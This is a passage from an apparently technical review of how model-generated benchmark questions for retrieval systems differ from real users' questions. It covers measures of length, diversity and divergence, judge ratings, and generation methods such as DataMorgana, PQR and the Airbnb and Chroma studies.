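Adding keyword search looks worthwhile on the generated questions, but it brought no gain on the students' questions, and the winning set-up took eight times as long as the fastest one. The three retrievers are effectively tied, since the difference between 0.527 and 0.545 is three questions out of 165. Long questions give a keyword search more words to match, and the students' questions were too short to benefit.

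A stress test should also be harder than normal use in some respect, but the generated questions were much easier for these retrievers. The questions also did not test whether the system can decline to answer, because each had a source.

Real questions also have a weakness, because a retriever can score well on them while ignoring their content. One that always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the students' questions, as high as the best actual retriever, but only 0.233 on the generated ones. So a team has good reason to use both kinds, provided that it reports the scores separately and doesn't present the score on generated questions as a forecast of performance with real users.

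### Measuring single questions

Suppose a council has four real questions and four generated ones. (All eight are invented.)

| Typed by residents | Written by a model |
|---|---|
| got a new car what about my permit | What is the procedure for appealing a parking penalty charge? |
| permit cost | What is the fee for replacing a lost resident parking permit? |
| lost my permitt | What is the deadline for submitting a variation request? |
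| can my mum park outside my house | Which documents must a resident submit to obtain visitor permits? |

Several measures can be worked out by hand.

| Measure | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Standard deviation of length | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 1.1 | 8.7 |
| Misspellings per 100 words | 5 | 0 |
| Share with the most common opening | 25% | 75% |
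| N-gram diversity (maximum 4) | 3.80 | 3.50 |

**Length.** One can compare the mean and standard deviation of question length in a benchmark with those of users' questions. The standard deviation is √(Σ(x − m)²/n), where x is the length of each question, m is the mean length and n is the number of questions. It is as important as the mean, because a set can have the right average length and still contain no two-word questions.

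The model's questions have 40 words and 69 syllables in four sentences, so their **Flesch-Kincaid grade** is 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 69/40 − 15.59, or 8.7. The formula can mislead on chat messages. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated ones. The real users' messages had a grade of 11.4, higher than those of five of the six simulators that worked from a prompt. Real users often leave out full stops, so the formula treats several sentences as one long one, which may explain much of their high grade.

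**Word rarity.** A simple measure of word rarity is the average of −log₁₀ p over all words, where p is a word's share of a large collection of text. A word that makes up one in a thousand words scores 3, and one in a million scores 6. A collection of general English is a poor reference for specialists' questions, because terms such as "LHD" (left-hand drive) are rare in it but familiar to car dealers. A related and easier check is the share of grammatical words such as "the" and "for". Ventirozos and colleagues found that these made up 20.8% of the words in live car searches but 42.3% in the annotators' queries.

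A grammar checker can count the errors in questions automatically, though it will also flag some product names. A realistic error rate is weak evidence of realism by itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 playing a generic user had an error rate of 9.9, close to the real users' 9.2, but it wrote 659 words per conversation while the real users wrote 150.

### Measuring repetition

One can count how many questions share an opening. Three of the model's four questions begin with "What is the". Counting part-of-speech patterns, as Filice and colleagues did, also catches openings that differ in a single word.

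**N-gram diversity.** An n-gram is a run of n words. The score adds up four fractions:

diversity = Σ (distinct n-grams ÷ all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

In the model's set, 27 of 40 words are distinct, as are 32 of 36 pairs, 30 of 32 runs of three and all 28 runs of four. The sum of these proportions is 0.675 + 0.889 + 0.938 + 1, or 3.50.

The **compression ratio** is the size of a file of questions divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. Compression replaces repeated strings, so a high ratio means much repetition. For the coronavirus articles, Filice and colleagues report a ratio of 5.58 for unguided questions and 3.38 for the volunteers' questions. Some researchers divide the other way round, so readers need to check which version a study uses. The measure needs far more text than eight questions.

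**Average embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns each question into a vector that represents its meaning. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different questions:

similarity = Σ sim(q, q′) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. Questions about the same topic score high regardless of who wrote them, so both sets of questions should cover the same documents.

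*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) offers most of these repetition measures in one software package, and Filice and colleagues took theirs from it.

### Comparing two whole sets

The measures so far give one number per set. A divergence compares the full distributions, for example the share of questions at each length. If p is the share of real questions in a category and q the share of generated ones, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

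KL = Σ p × ln(p/q)

This measure is 0 when the shares are identical. The Airbnb data show why it is useful. Wei and colleagues compared real queries with 500 survey answers and with queries generated by several methods, two of which are included here.

| Queries | Mean words | Standard deviation | 1–2 words | 3–8 words | 9 or more | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4.4 | 3.9 | 34.9% | 55.1% | 10.0% | – |
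| Survey answers | 7.2 | 6.2 | 15.6% | 56.8% | 27.6% | 0.15 |
| Model, given one listing | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 9.51 |
| Wei and colleagues' own method | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.9% | 85.3% | 10.8% | 1.01 |

The survey answers match real users' queries worst by mean length but easily best by KL divergence, because their lengths vary as those of real queries do. With only the three length bands, the KL divergence for the last row is 0.349 × ln(0.349/0.039) + 0.551 × ln(0.551/0.853) + 0.100 × ln(0.100/0.108), or about 0.52. Wei and colleagues' figure of 1.01 is higher, presumably because they used finer divisions.

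The figure of 9.51 needs more caution. If real users sometimes write two-word queries and the model never does, q is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Software avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, and the result depends heavily on that number. So 9.51 shows that the model never writes the shortest queries, but not that the match is nine times worse in practice than a match with a divergence of 1.01.

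The Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance both avoid the problem. The first compares each distribution with the average of the two, and with base-2 logarithms it always lies between 0 and 1. The second, which Liu and colleagues use for length, is the average amount by which the values in one set must move to match the other. For sets of equal size, one can compute it by sorting both and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank. The residents' questions have 2, 3, 7 and 8 words and the model's have 9, 10, 10 and 11, so the gaps are 7, 7, 3 and 3, and the distance is 5 words.

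A classifier can look for many kinds of differences at once. The team trains it on part of both sets and tests it on the rest. If the sets are equally large and its accuracy stays near 50%, it can't tell them apart. The first version should use length alone, since that may be enough to separate the sets. In the example, the rule "more than eight words" separates them perfectly, and in the university study length alone would do nearly as well. The team can then match the two sets on length and train again to see what other differences remain. If one classifier can't separate the sets, another still might, as the different detectors for UserLM-2.0 showed.

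### Why more diverse can mean less realistic

Most diversity scores rise when questions use rare words. Teams often try to raise these scores because they assume that real users vary a lot. If ten residents ask about a "permit", the repeated word lowers the set's n-gram diversity. A model that writes "permit", "authorisation", "entitlement" and "dispensation" in turn will score higher, although no resident talks like that.

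To test for this trap, Filice and colleagues generated one set of questions from simulated experts and another from simulated non-experts. The experts' set scored as more diverse on every measure they used, though they don't report by how much. They conclude that the measures penalise simple language and don't reward a mixture of plain and technical questions, which is a kind of diversity a benchmark should have.

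Other studies found that unrealistic text scored high on diversity. Liu and colleagues used MTLD, a measure of how long a text runs before its share of distinct words falls below a set level. Real users' messages scored 59, while those of the six prompted simulators scored between 112 and 153. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compared prose by people and models and found that the models' texts were 8.5% less compressible, and so more diverse by that measure.

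The bias doesn't always decide the result, since the unguided coronavirus questions still scored as less diverse than the volunteers' questions. A high diversity score therefore isn't evidence that the questions are realistic, though a low one can reveal a problem.

Lu and colleagues handle this better by treating the score of real shoppers' questions as a target instead of trying to exceed it. But a score close to the target doesn't guarantee realistic questions. Real questions had an MTLD (a measure of lexical diversity) of 89 and a realism score of 4.51 out of 5. One method's questions came within 10% of that MTLD, at 81, but scored only 2.66 for realism.

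### People and models as judges

Judges can read questions and rate how realistic they are. Lu and colleagues had three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, rate each question from 1 to 5 for how likely a real shopper was to have written it, and averaged the ratings. They also had three people rate 300 questions from 1 to 3. The models' and people's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73.

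| Source of the questions | Models' rating (1–5) | People's rating (1–3) |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 4.51 | 2.69 |
| GEPA | 3.81 | 2.24 |
| PQR | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| ACE | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| TAP | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| PAIR | 1.83 | 1.51 |

The models' ratings separate good sources from bad ones, but they are less reliable when sources are close in quality. They ranked GEPA above PQR, although the people clearly preferred PQR. The correlation of 0.73 also covers questions ranging from real to obviously artificial, and it would probably be lower among questions that are all fairly good, which is where a team most needs help. Models also tend to overestimate what people commonly know, so they may fail to flag answer-side concepts.

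The people's ratings are an imperfect standard too. The three raters agreed moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, where 1 is perfect), and all of them worked on shopping assistants, so they judged as developers rather than as shoppers. The raters and the models were also given written descriptions of a realistic question, and both descriptions called for lower ratings for wordy or formal questions. This shared criterion may explain some of the agreement between people and models. It is probably accurate for shoppers, but a judge using it would mark down many genuine WildChat requests for stories.

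Judges who read one question at a time also can't see the distribution across the whole set. Liu and colleagues criticise the usual way of judging simulated conversations for this reason. "House near beach with pool, close to Santa Monica" is a plausible Airbnb search, so a judge would have little reason to reject it. The problem is visible only in the full set of queries, nearly 99% of which have between three and eight words.

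A common alternative is to have a judge sort real and generated texts, and to treat accuracy near 50% as success. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a final round in which a judge sorted 30 real and 30 generated course reviews and was right 43.3% of the time. With so few reviews, the 95% interval was 31.6% to 55.9%, too wide to conclude that the two kinds were indistinguishable. The judge also recognised none of the generated reviews, which means it called 56 of the 60 reviews real. Calling almost everything real gives about 50% accuracy however bad the generated texts are, so a team should report the judge's accuracy on each kind separately.

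### With 100 real questions

No study has tested a complete procedure for small teams, but the evidence supports these steps.

1. Remove questions that contain personal data. Ventirozos and colleagues discarded 257 of 15,562 logged queries for this reason.
2. Split the rest in half at random. Use one half to write and adjust the prompt, and keep the other for checking the result. Otherwise the generated questions may match only the examples that the team has already seen.
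3. Compare lengths first, using the median, the shares of short, medium and long questions, and the Wasserstein distance. Then count question marks, misspellings and the most common opening.
4. Find out how large a difference chance can produce. Split the real questions into random halves a few hundred times and measure the distance between the halves each time. Then compare the real questions with generated samples of the same size as a half. Kucia and Gawlik made a similar check on topics. Random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.016 on average, while the real questions differed from it by 0.203.
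5. Mix the unused real questions with as many generated ones, and ask two or three people who deal with users to sort them. With 100 questions in total, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 10 percentage points.
6. List the words that appear only in the generated questions, and have a person decide which ones a user would know before getting an answer.
7. Run the systems under test on both sets. All 100 real questions can serve here, provided that someone has found their answers. If the two sets favour different systems by more than chance would explain, the real questions should decide.

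The first six steps take perhaps a day or two. The last takes longer but is the most informative, because two sets of questions can differ in style and still lead to the same decision.

### With no real questions

A team without a log of user questions should start by writing down who will use the system and whether they will type into a search box or a chat window. The organisation may already have a close substitute, such as searches on its website. Support emails are useful for finding topics, but they will probably be longer than the questions users would type.

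The next best source is a survey. Wei and colleagues described a trip to each participant, asked what they would type into a search box, and got 500 usable queries before launch. It is probably safer to ask people for questions they have recently needed answered, as Kucia and Gawlik did, because scenario cards lengthened the queries in the car study. In either case, participants should not see the documents.

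Survey answers still tend to be too long. At Airbnb, 27.6% of them had nine words or more, compared with 10.0% of the real queries that came later, and very short ones were less than half as common as among the real queries. For a search box, survey answers therefore give a rough upper limit on length, and generated questions that exceed it are very likely too long. Survey questions should stay in the test even if no document answers them, because real users will ask such questions too.

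Before launch, the team can report how well the system covers the documents, but it has little basis for predicting how often users will get a correct answer. After launch, it should replace the survey answers with real questions as soon as possible. Wei and colleagues add as many as 200 real queries a week to their examples, sampling separately from four length bands so that the examples include one- and two-word queries.

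## How can the bias be corrected?

A team can give the generating model better instructions or show it real users' questions. Instructions need no user data and can change the generated questions a great deal, but most of the evidence for them concerns variety, not realism. Real examples can bring the generated questions closer to what users ask, but scores can still be too high, and very short questions remain rare.

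### Drawing new instructions for every question

If a fixed prompt keeps producing the same kind of question, the prompt can be changed each time. DataMorgana, a tool by Filice and colleagues, does this by drawing part of the instructions at random. Someone who knows the expected users first writes a configuration file with several sets of categories. Each category has a description in ordinary language and an optional probability. The default sets are listed below.

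| What varies | Categories |
|---|---|
| Answer | A short fact; an open-ended explanation |
| Premise | None; a short opening statement about the asker |
| Phrasing | Natural, under 10 words; natural, 10 or more; keywords, under 7 words; keywords, 7 or more |
| Wording | Close to the document's; far from it |
| User | Expert; novice |

The first four sets allow 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 kinds of question. For the coronavirus articles, the team replaced the two users with four (patient, doctor, clinical researcher and public health authority), which gives 128 combinations. The tool then writes one question at a time.

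1. It draws one category from each set, according to the probabilities.
2. It samples a document.
3. It puts the document and the descriptions of the drawn categories into a prompt.
4. The generating model writes three candidate questions with answers.
5. A filter removes candidates that make no sense without the document, don't fit the drawn categories, or have an answer that the document doesn't support. If several survive, the tool picks one at random.

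Suppose the city council from the parking example uses the tool, and it samples the passage about changing vehicles. One draw might look like this (the probabilities are invented).

| Set | Drawn category | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| User | Resident who doesn't know the council's terms | 0.8 |
| Answer | Open-ended explanation | 0.6 |
| Premise | None | 0.7 |
| Phrasing | Keywords, under 7 words | 0.5 |
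| Wording | Far from the document's | 0.7 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.118, so about 12% of the benchmark would come from this combination. The three candidates might be "new car parking permit", "vehicle change variation request" and "What should I do about my permit now that I have a different car?" The filter should reject the second because it uses the council's own terms and the third because it is a full sentence. The first is fairly close to what the resident typed.

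It is close because somebody at the council guessed correctly that half of the users type keywords and that most don't know the official terms. As Kucia and Gawlik point out, configurable tools still depend on assumptions about future traffic. The tool also draws each category separately, so clerks and residents get the same mix of phrasing, although clerks may well write longer and more precise questions. Separate draws can also contradict each other, for example when one requires fewer than seven keywords and another requires an opening statement about the asker, and the first version of the tool did nothing to prevent this.

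In a later version, which Filice and colleagues describe in their enterprise paper, the prompt instructs the model to write a single question and to ignore the user's characteristics when it writes the answer, so that a novice's question still gets a complete reference answer.

### More variety, but is it more realism?

The tool made the coronavirus questions much less repetitive. Lower numbers in this table mean more variety. The first column gives the fraction of questions that share four consecutive words with another question, the second gives the compression ratio of the questions' parts of speech, and the third gives their average similarity in meaning.

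| Questions | Repeated four-word run | Grammar compression | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.920 | 7.86 | 0.301 |
| DataMorgana | 0.372 | 5.58 | 0.249 |
| DataMorgana, no question categories | 0.908 | 6.95 | 0.296 |
| DataMorgana, no user categories | 0.401 | 5.65 | 0.247 |
| Biomedical volunteers | 0.365 | 6.21 | 0.182 |

Describing the form of the question reduced repetition far more than describing the person asking it. With only the user categories, the questions were almost as repetitive as unguided ones. A team with little time should therefore probably start with instructions like "keywords only, fewer than seven words" rather than "write as a patient".

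The comparison is uneven, however, because there were 32 combinations of question categories and only four users. Shorter questions also contain fewer four-word runs, so part of the drop in the first column may come from length.

Filice and colleagues measured the variety of the questions but did not test whether they match real traffic. Their results for Wikipedia, where the human questions are real Google queries, are a reason for caution. A repeated four-word run appeared in 53.3% of the unguided questions, 35.7% of the real queries and 14.0% of DataMorgana's questions, so DataMorgana reduced repetition too far and ended up slightly further from real users than unguided generation. On similarity in meaning, DataMorgana's questions were closer to the real queries, scoring 0.052 compared with 0.068 for the unguided questions, but the real queries scored 0.016.

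Ten printed DataMorgana questions about coronaviruses give a rough idea of length. They range from 6 to 26 words and average 11.1, compared with 16.5 for the unguided questions and 7.9 for the volunteers' questions.

For the enterprise paper, the team wrote a configuration meant to imitate the volunteers. The user is always a clinical researcher, the phrasing is always natural and under ten words, and the answer can be a fact or an explanation. The one-line instruction on phrasing brought the average length close to the volunteers' but left the range too narrow. The eight generated questions printed in the paper average 8.0 words, compared with 6.5 for the eight volunteers' questions printed alongside. The generated questions all have between 6 and 10 words, while the volunteers' range from 3 ("What is RANBP2?") to 11.

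Filice and colleagues argue that simple methods can make questions realistic and that diversity is the harder problem. That looks right for average length. But a set of questions that lacks the shortest ones is also unrealistic, and methods that use real queries also have this problem.

Guidance can also make questions less answerable from their source documents. A judge model scored how well each document could answer its question. On Wikipedia, DataMorgana's guided questions scored 0.86 and the unguided ones 0.96. On a government agency's documents for citizens, the scores were 0.82 and 0.96. A model that has to satisfy several conditions at once seems to write questions that are less closely tied to the text, so guided questions need more checking.

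### A competition built on generated questions

DataMorgana generated all the test questions for the LiveRAG challenge, which ran from March to May 2025. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, report that 25 teams answered 500 unseen questions within two hours. All the teams used the same 15 million web documents and the same language model to write their answers. The organisers configured DataMorgana with seven sets of question categories, one of which controlled the level of spelling and grammar mistakes, and four kinds of user (novice, expert, researcher and journalist).

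The organisers wanted questions of varying difficulty, and they had no real users to compare with. The four examples they print are all complete, correctly spelled questions of 8 to 15 words. One asks which solar cycles a particular temperature study identified, which few people would ask unless they already knew of the study.

Most teams also used the tool to prepare. *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* (2025) describes a practice set of 100 questions, half of which needed two documents. *RAGtifier* (2025) added its own categories, generated 10,000 questions, and used 500 of them to choose between two search indexes. This was sensible because the contest's test questions came from the same tool. A company that chose its search index this way would be tuning its product to the assumptions it had put in the tool's configuration.

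Generated sets can also label too few passages as relevant. DataMorgana identifies at most two per question, although others may answer it too. For this reason, *UiS-IAI@LiveRAG* also tested its search on 301 TREC queries, using many documents that assessors had graded for each query.

The organisers later released 895 of the questions as a benchmark, *LiveRAG*, with each question's categories and the average score of the systems that answered it. Researchers could use this data to compare scores on keyword queries and full sentences, or on misspelled and clean questions. This would show how the form of a question affects scores, but not how often real users choose that form.

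Some generators aim instead for broad coverage and questions hard enough to distinguish between systems. *CoverSynth* (2026) presents one such method. On one document collection, 91% of the human-written questions could be answered by all 12 search systems, compared with only 12% of the CoverSynth questions. Such a set is a stress test and can't predict how well a system will serve ordinary users.

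### Instructions that improve with feedback

A team can have a model revise the instructions instead of guessing the right ones in advance. PQR, by Lu and colleagues, runs in a loop to find questions that a shopper might plausibly ask and that a shopping assistant answers badly.

1. A model writes questions about a product from an initial prompt. The assistant answers them, and a judge model scores the answers.
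2. The system rewrites the most promising questions. It changes characters, words or whole sentences, or gives the asker a persona, a tone or a situation. It keeps the rewrites, and the kinds of rewriting, that lower the assistant's score most.
3. A model reviews the results. It explains which questions look unnatural and which features made the assistant fail or succeed.
4. The system writes three new prompts. The first builds on what has already caused failures, the second tries a contrasting approach, and the third targets the kind of failure that has come up least. All three include the advice on sounding natural.

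With GPT-5-mini as the generating model, 56.3% of PQR's questions received unhelpful answers, compared with 31.6% to 45.6% for four other methods. Those methods used 1.1 to 2.8 times as many tokens per question as PQR.

PQR has better evidence of realism than DataMorgana, since people rated its questions almost as realistic as those of real shoppers. Lu and colleagues used real shoppers' questions as a reference for judging the results, while the loop runs on product information and feedback from models. But the method deliberately selects questions that cause trouble, so the 56.3% would not show how often shoppers get unhelpful answers, even if every question could have come from a shopper.

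### Adding real questions to the prompt

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of which tasks language models prefer, uses a prompt that combines detailed instructions with a small amount of real material. One experiment needed questions that would lead a model to write the kind of essay it writes when left free, and that could pass as questions from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. Llama 3.3 70B received an essay and wrote a question that the essay might answer. The prompt contained the essay and three other parts.

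- Eight real Quora questions, drawn at random from a fixed list of 20.
- A random style for length, grammar, capital letters and structure. A question might have to be very short, all in lower case, or followed by "Why?"
- A list of banned habits, including semicolons, chains of sub-questions, and the pattern "What role does X play in Y, and how can we Z".

The random style matters because it makes the questions differ from one another, whereas the bans apply to all of them. In the printed example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a lower-case question about why scientists are only now discovering "all this cool stuff about them". The question sounds casual but has 17 words, about as many as an unguided question.

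The team doesn't report a test of how well these questions match real ones. The model was told to write messy questions, but the real questions in the comparison set were cleaner than typical Quora questions, because a person had rejected any with grammatical problems or unclear phrasing.

Examples alone may do very little to correct the bias. Wei and colleagues compared several methods with live queries to Airbnb's search, including one that only showed the model survey answers as examples. The table also shows three other methods. KL is the divergence between the lengths of the generated queries and those of real users' queries.

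| What the model received | Mean words | Standard deviation | 1–2 words | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One listing and survey answers as examples | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 9.33 |
| Two listings, no examples | 16.4 | 5.3 | 0.0% | 12.91 |
| Two listings and a survey answer | 6.2 | 2.5 | 3.9% | 1.01 |
| Two listings and a real query | 5.5 | 2.1 | 8.1% | 0.75 |
| (Real users) | 4.4 | 3.9 | 34.9% | – |

With survey answers as examples, the model wrote six-word queries nearly every time, much as it did without any examples (a KL of 9.51). The methods in the third and fourth rows did far better. For each query, they give the model two listings from the same past search, one that a guest booked or showed strong interest in and one that drew less interest, along with one survey answer or real query as a pattern. The model must write a query that suits the first listing better than the second. Some prompts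 require it to keep the pattern's structure and change the details, while others allow more freedom.

It isn't clear which ingredient helped. The pairs of listings made queries much longer when used alone. The strictest prompts produced queries closest to those of real users in what they asked for, but the loosest prompts came closest in length. Real queries also seem to work better as patterns than survey answers do, but the 95% intervals for the two divergences overlap (0.50 to 1.13 and 0.69 to 2.55), so the difference could be due to chance.

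Even the best of these methods rarely produced the shortest queries. Where a real user typed "cabin", the model wrote "cozy mountain cabin near ski resort". Real users mentioned about two features per query, and the model about three. Wei and colleagues blame both the detailed listings in the prompt and the scarcity of short survey answers. The listings are probably the harder cause to fix, since short queries were still rare when the patterns came from real users.

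Results also differ among other studies that put human queries in the prompt. In the Danish encyclopedia study, GPT-5.2 was given real queries and still wrote three times as many words as users did. In another study, GPT-3.5 came close to the length of crowdworkers' queries when its prompt included examples and a typical length. Stating the length may explain the difference, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

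### What real examples did to the scores

A closer match in style is worth more if it also makes the scores more accurate. *Generative Benchmarking*, a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and colleagues from the search-database company Chroma, provides the most direct evidence. It is a vendor's report and uses data from only one company. The queries came from the support bot of Weights & Biases, a software company that employs one of the report's authors.

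The team had 2,003 distinct queries from the bot's users. They checked 693 by hand, found a matching document for 560, and left out the other 133. They also used a model to remove documents that users were unlikely to ask about, such as news of a start-up's funding, which cut the collection from 13,319 documents to 8,490. Even after five rounds of revision, this filter agreed with people's labels on only 75.2% of a sample of documents, up from 46%.

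Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote one query per document. The unguided prompt was only an instruction to write a query relevant to the text. The guided prompt added some context about the use case, example queries from users, and a note that such queries may not be complete questions.

Search scores were higher on the unguided queries than on the real ones, which could make a system look better than it is. Guidance narrowed this gap. The team also measured how similar each query was to its document and compared the distributions for real and generated queries. Guidance reduced the divergence between the two distributions from 0.207 to 0.159, or by about 23%, though this does not directly measure differences in length or style.

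The remaining gap is easiest to see in the scores of the four embedding models, which match queries to documents by meaning.

| Embedding model | Recall@10, real | Recall@10, guided | nDCG@10, real | nDCG@10, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large | 0.670 | 0.679 | 0.402 | 0.512 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.552 | 0.602 | 0.356 | 0.454 |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 0.511 | 0.532 | 0.341 | 0.389 |
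| text-embedding-3-small | 0.439 | 0.530 | 0.282 | 0.397 |

For the weakest model, Recall@10 was 0.530 on guided queries and 0.439 on real ones, so the benchmark overstated its performance by about a fifth. For the strongest model, the two figures were almost the same. The guided queries overstated every model's nDCG@10 by 0.05 to 0.12.

Hong and colleagues emphasise that the generated queries generally kept the models in the right order. By Recall@10 they did, but jina-embeddings-v3's lead over text-embedding-3-small shrank from 0.072 on real queries to 0.002 on the guided ones. By nDCG@10, the two models swapped places. Hong and colleagues play this down because the scores are close, but that is true only on the generated queries, since jina-embeddings-v3 led by 0.059 on real ones. A team using the generated queries to choose between these two models could have picked the worse one, even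 with real examples in the prompt.

The scores on real queries also somewhat overstate performance. About 19% of the queries the team checked had no matching document, and a support bot has to handle those too.

Before turning to the support bot, Hong and colleagues ran tests on public datasets and found that 11.9% of the queries Claude wrote for English Wikipedia passages were identical or nearly identical to queries in an existing benchmark. A few matched word for word, presumably because the model had seen them in training. Such queries could pass any test of similarity to the existing set without showing that the model can imitate users. Showing the model the existing query and asking for a different one reduced the average similarity from 0.716 to 0.628. A company working with private documents is much less likely to have this problem.

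### When long questions are the goal

For some tests, short questions are less realistic than long ones. People increasingly use several sentences to explain what they want to chatbots that can search the web, while most search benchmarks still use queries of only a few words. The organisers of the RAG track at TREC 2025 therefore wanted long questions, which they call narratives. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Generation of Long-Form Queries*, describe how they made 105 of them.

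1. They pooled short queries from earlier search test sets.
2. Software grouped queries with similar meanings, with at least four in each group. The team treated each group as if one person had typed all of it in a single session.
3. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each turned the group into a first-person request of two or three sentences. Each model then rewrote the other's version, which gave four versions in all.
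4. A person chose the best version.

The finished narratives are about 46 words long, judging by the average number of sentences and of words per sentence, compared with about nine words for the previous year's queries. That length falls between the averages for factual lookups and for other requests in *Search Arena*, so it is plausible for a request that needs more than one fact.

The needs behind the narratives are less convincing. One group contained queries about nation building, the meaning of "grassroots organization", and the meaning of "community" in science. The resulting narrative starts "I want a thorough understanding of what makes up a community" and covers all of these topics. Different people probably typed these queries for unrelated reasons, and it is hard to imagine one person wanting the whole list. The prompt even included a suggestion to add a topic from outside the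 group. The topics therefore come from search queries, but a model invented the connection between them. Some of the queries may not have come from users, since one source, TREC's 2023 Deep Learning track, included model-written ones.

Having two models rewrite each other's text was meant to remove the habits of each, but it averaged them. This helped with sentence length, because one model wrote longer sentences than people do and the other wrote shorter ones. Averaging can't remove a habit that both models have, such as overusing connectors like "and" or "because". Human-written narratives from a 2006 TREC task used 2.2 connectors per sentence, while GPT-4.1 used 5.7, Gemini used 3.4 and the combined version used 4.7.

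The team also tested whether people could tell generated narratives from human-written ones. Three annotators saw 25 human-written narratives from 2006 and 25 generated ones. By majority vote, they judged 11 of the generated narratives (44%) and 19 of the human ones (76%) to be human-written. This suggests they could tell the two apart to some extent, though with so few narratives the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

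A more basic limitation is that the annotators saw the track's narratives only after GPT-5 had rewritten them in the style of the 2006 task. Every request in that task begins with something like "The analyst is interested in". The result therefore shows how well a model can imitate that style, and gives little evidence that the original narratives resemble what people now type into a chatbot.

### What each method needs

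| Method | Data needed | Work per question | Evidence of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataMorgana | Documents and a guess about users | One generating call, plus checks | More variety; no test of the match with real queries |
| PQR | Product information and a working assistant | Repeated rounds of writing, answering and judging | People rated it 2.50 out of 3, real questions 2.69 |
| Quora-style prompt | 20 real questions | One call | No reported test |
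| Airbnb method | About 500 survey answers or real queries, plus booking records | One call of roughly 600 to 950 tokens | Length divergence of 1.01 or 0.75 from live queries |
| Chroma's method | Documents, context and example queries | One call, after filtering the documents | Divergence down from 0.207 to 0.159; scores still too high |
| TREC narratives | A large pool of short queries | Four calls and a human choice | People took 44% for human, after restyling |

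The evidence in the last column comes from different measures, so readers can't use it to rank the methods. The Airbnb and Chroma studies test how closely their questions match logged queries, and PQR uses real shoppers' questions to an assistant as its reference. Filice and colleagues compared DataMorgana's questions with real Google queries, but only on how varied each set was.

Two other corrections need more human data. Choosing the queries with the fewest answer-side concepts takes dozens of human queries for each task, and training a model to speak as a user takes thousands of conversations.

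A sensible first step for a small team is to collect 50 to 100 questions from the intended users or from people who know them well, as Kucia and Gawlik suggest. They note that their own survey may have made questions too short, because people put less effort into a survey than into a conversation with an assistant. At Airbnb, however, survey answers were longer than real searches. Survey questions can therefore be too short for a chat window or too long for a search box.

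Even a small collection of real questions can replace some of the guesses in a configuration. If 40 of 100 collected questions are bare keywords, the probability for keywords should be about 0.4. The team can then put a few of the questions in the prompt as examples and state the desired length. Each of these steps has some support, but nobody seems to have tested them together against a log.

### Correcting too far

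Telling a model to sound like a real person can produce a caricature. Lu and colleagues trace how PQR developed a question about a television. It began as "For the Sceptre TV, how many audio inputs?" After the system revised its prompt, the question became "How many audio inputs and can I use a 3.5mm cable?", which a shopper could easily have typed. The next step rewrote individual words and letters and produced "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The assistant failed to answer the part about the connector, so the question served its purpose, but it is less realistic than the one before. Somebody typing carelessly would write "use", not a misspelling of the more formal "utilize".

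Restyling can also reverse a bias. The TREC narratives had too many connectors, by 1.79 standard deviations compared with the human-written ones. GPT-5 then restyled them using a prompt that asked for simple sentences and included two human examples, which left them with too few connectors, by 2.00 standard deviations. When the team put the style instructions into the original prompts instead, the narratives still had too few, but by 1.24 standard deviations.

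A likely reason is that a fixed instruction applies to every question, while in the logs some people write carefully and others don't. If a prompt says that users make typos and write in lower case, most of the questions may contain a typo and hardly any a capital letter. Drawing the style at random, as DataMorgana and the Quora-style prompt do, avoids this only if the probabilities are realistic. If 5 of 100 real questions contain a misspelling, the category for misspelled questions should have a probability of about 0.05. The team should then count the misspellings in the output, because a model may not follow the instruction as expected.

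Slang is harder to set this way because it has no simple rate. It is probably safer to leave slang out of the instructions and rely on real examples for it.

### Protecting the people who wrote the examples

Real queries used as examples in a prompt can contain names, account numbers or details of an illness. If a team uses another company's model, that company receives every example. The model may also copy an example into the benchmark, which the team might then publish. Chroma's prompt includes an instruction not to repeat the examples, but a model can fail to follow it, so a team should compare each generated question with the examples and delete close copies.

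Removing names does not always make a query anonymous, because an unusual request can identify the person who made it. The risk is higher when the model bases a new question on a single query, since it may keep much of the original. Survey answers carry less risk, because the team can ask for permission and tell people not to include personal details. Other material in the prompt needs the same care. Wei and colleagues took their pairs of listings from booking records without customers' identities and removed personal information from the summaries of guests' reviews.

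A team that can't share any queries could still use its log to count how often people type keywords, misspell words or mention their own situation. If the team entered only those frequencies in the configuration, users' words would stay out of the prompt, but the generating model would have to invent the topics and phrasing, which are the parts it is most likely to get wrong.
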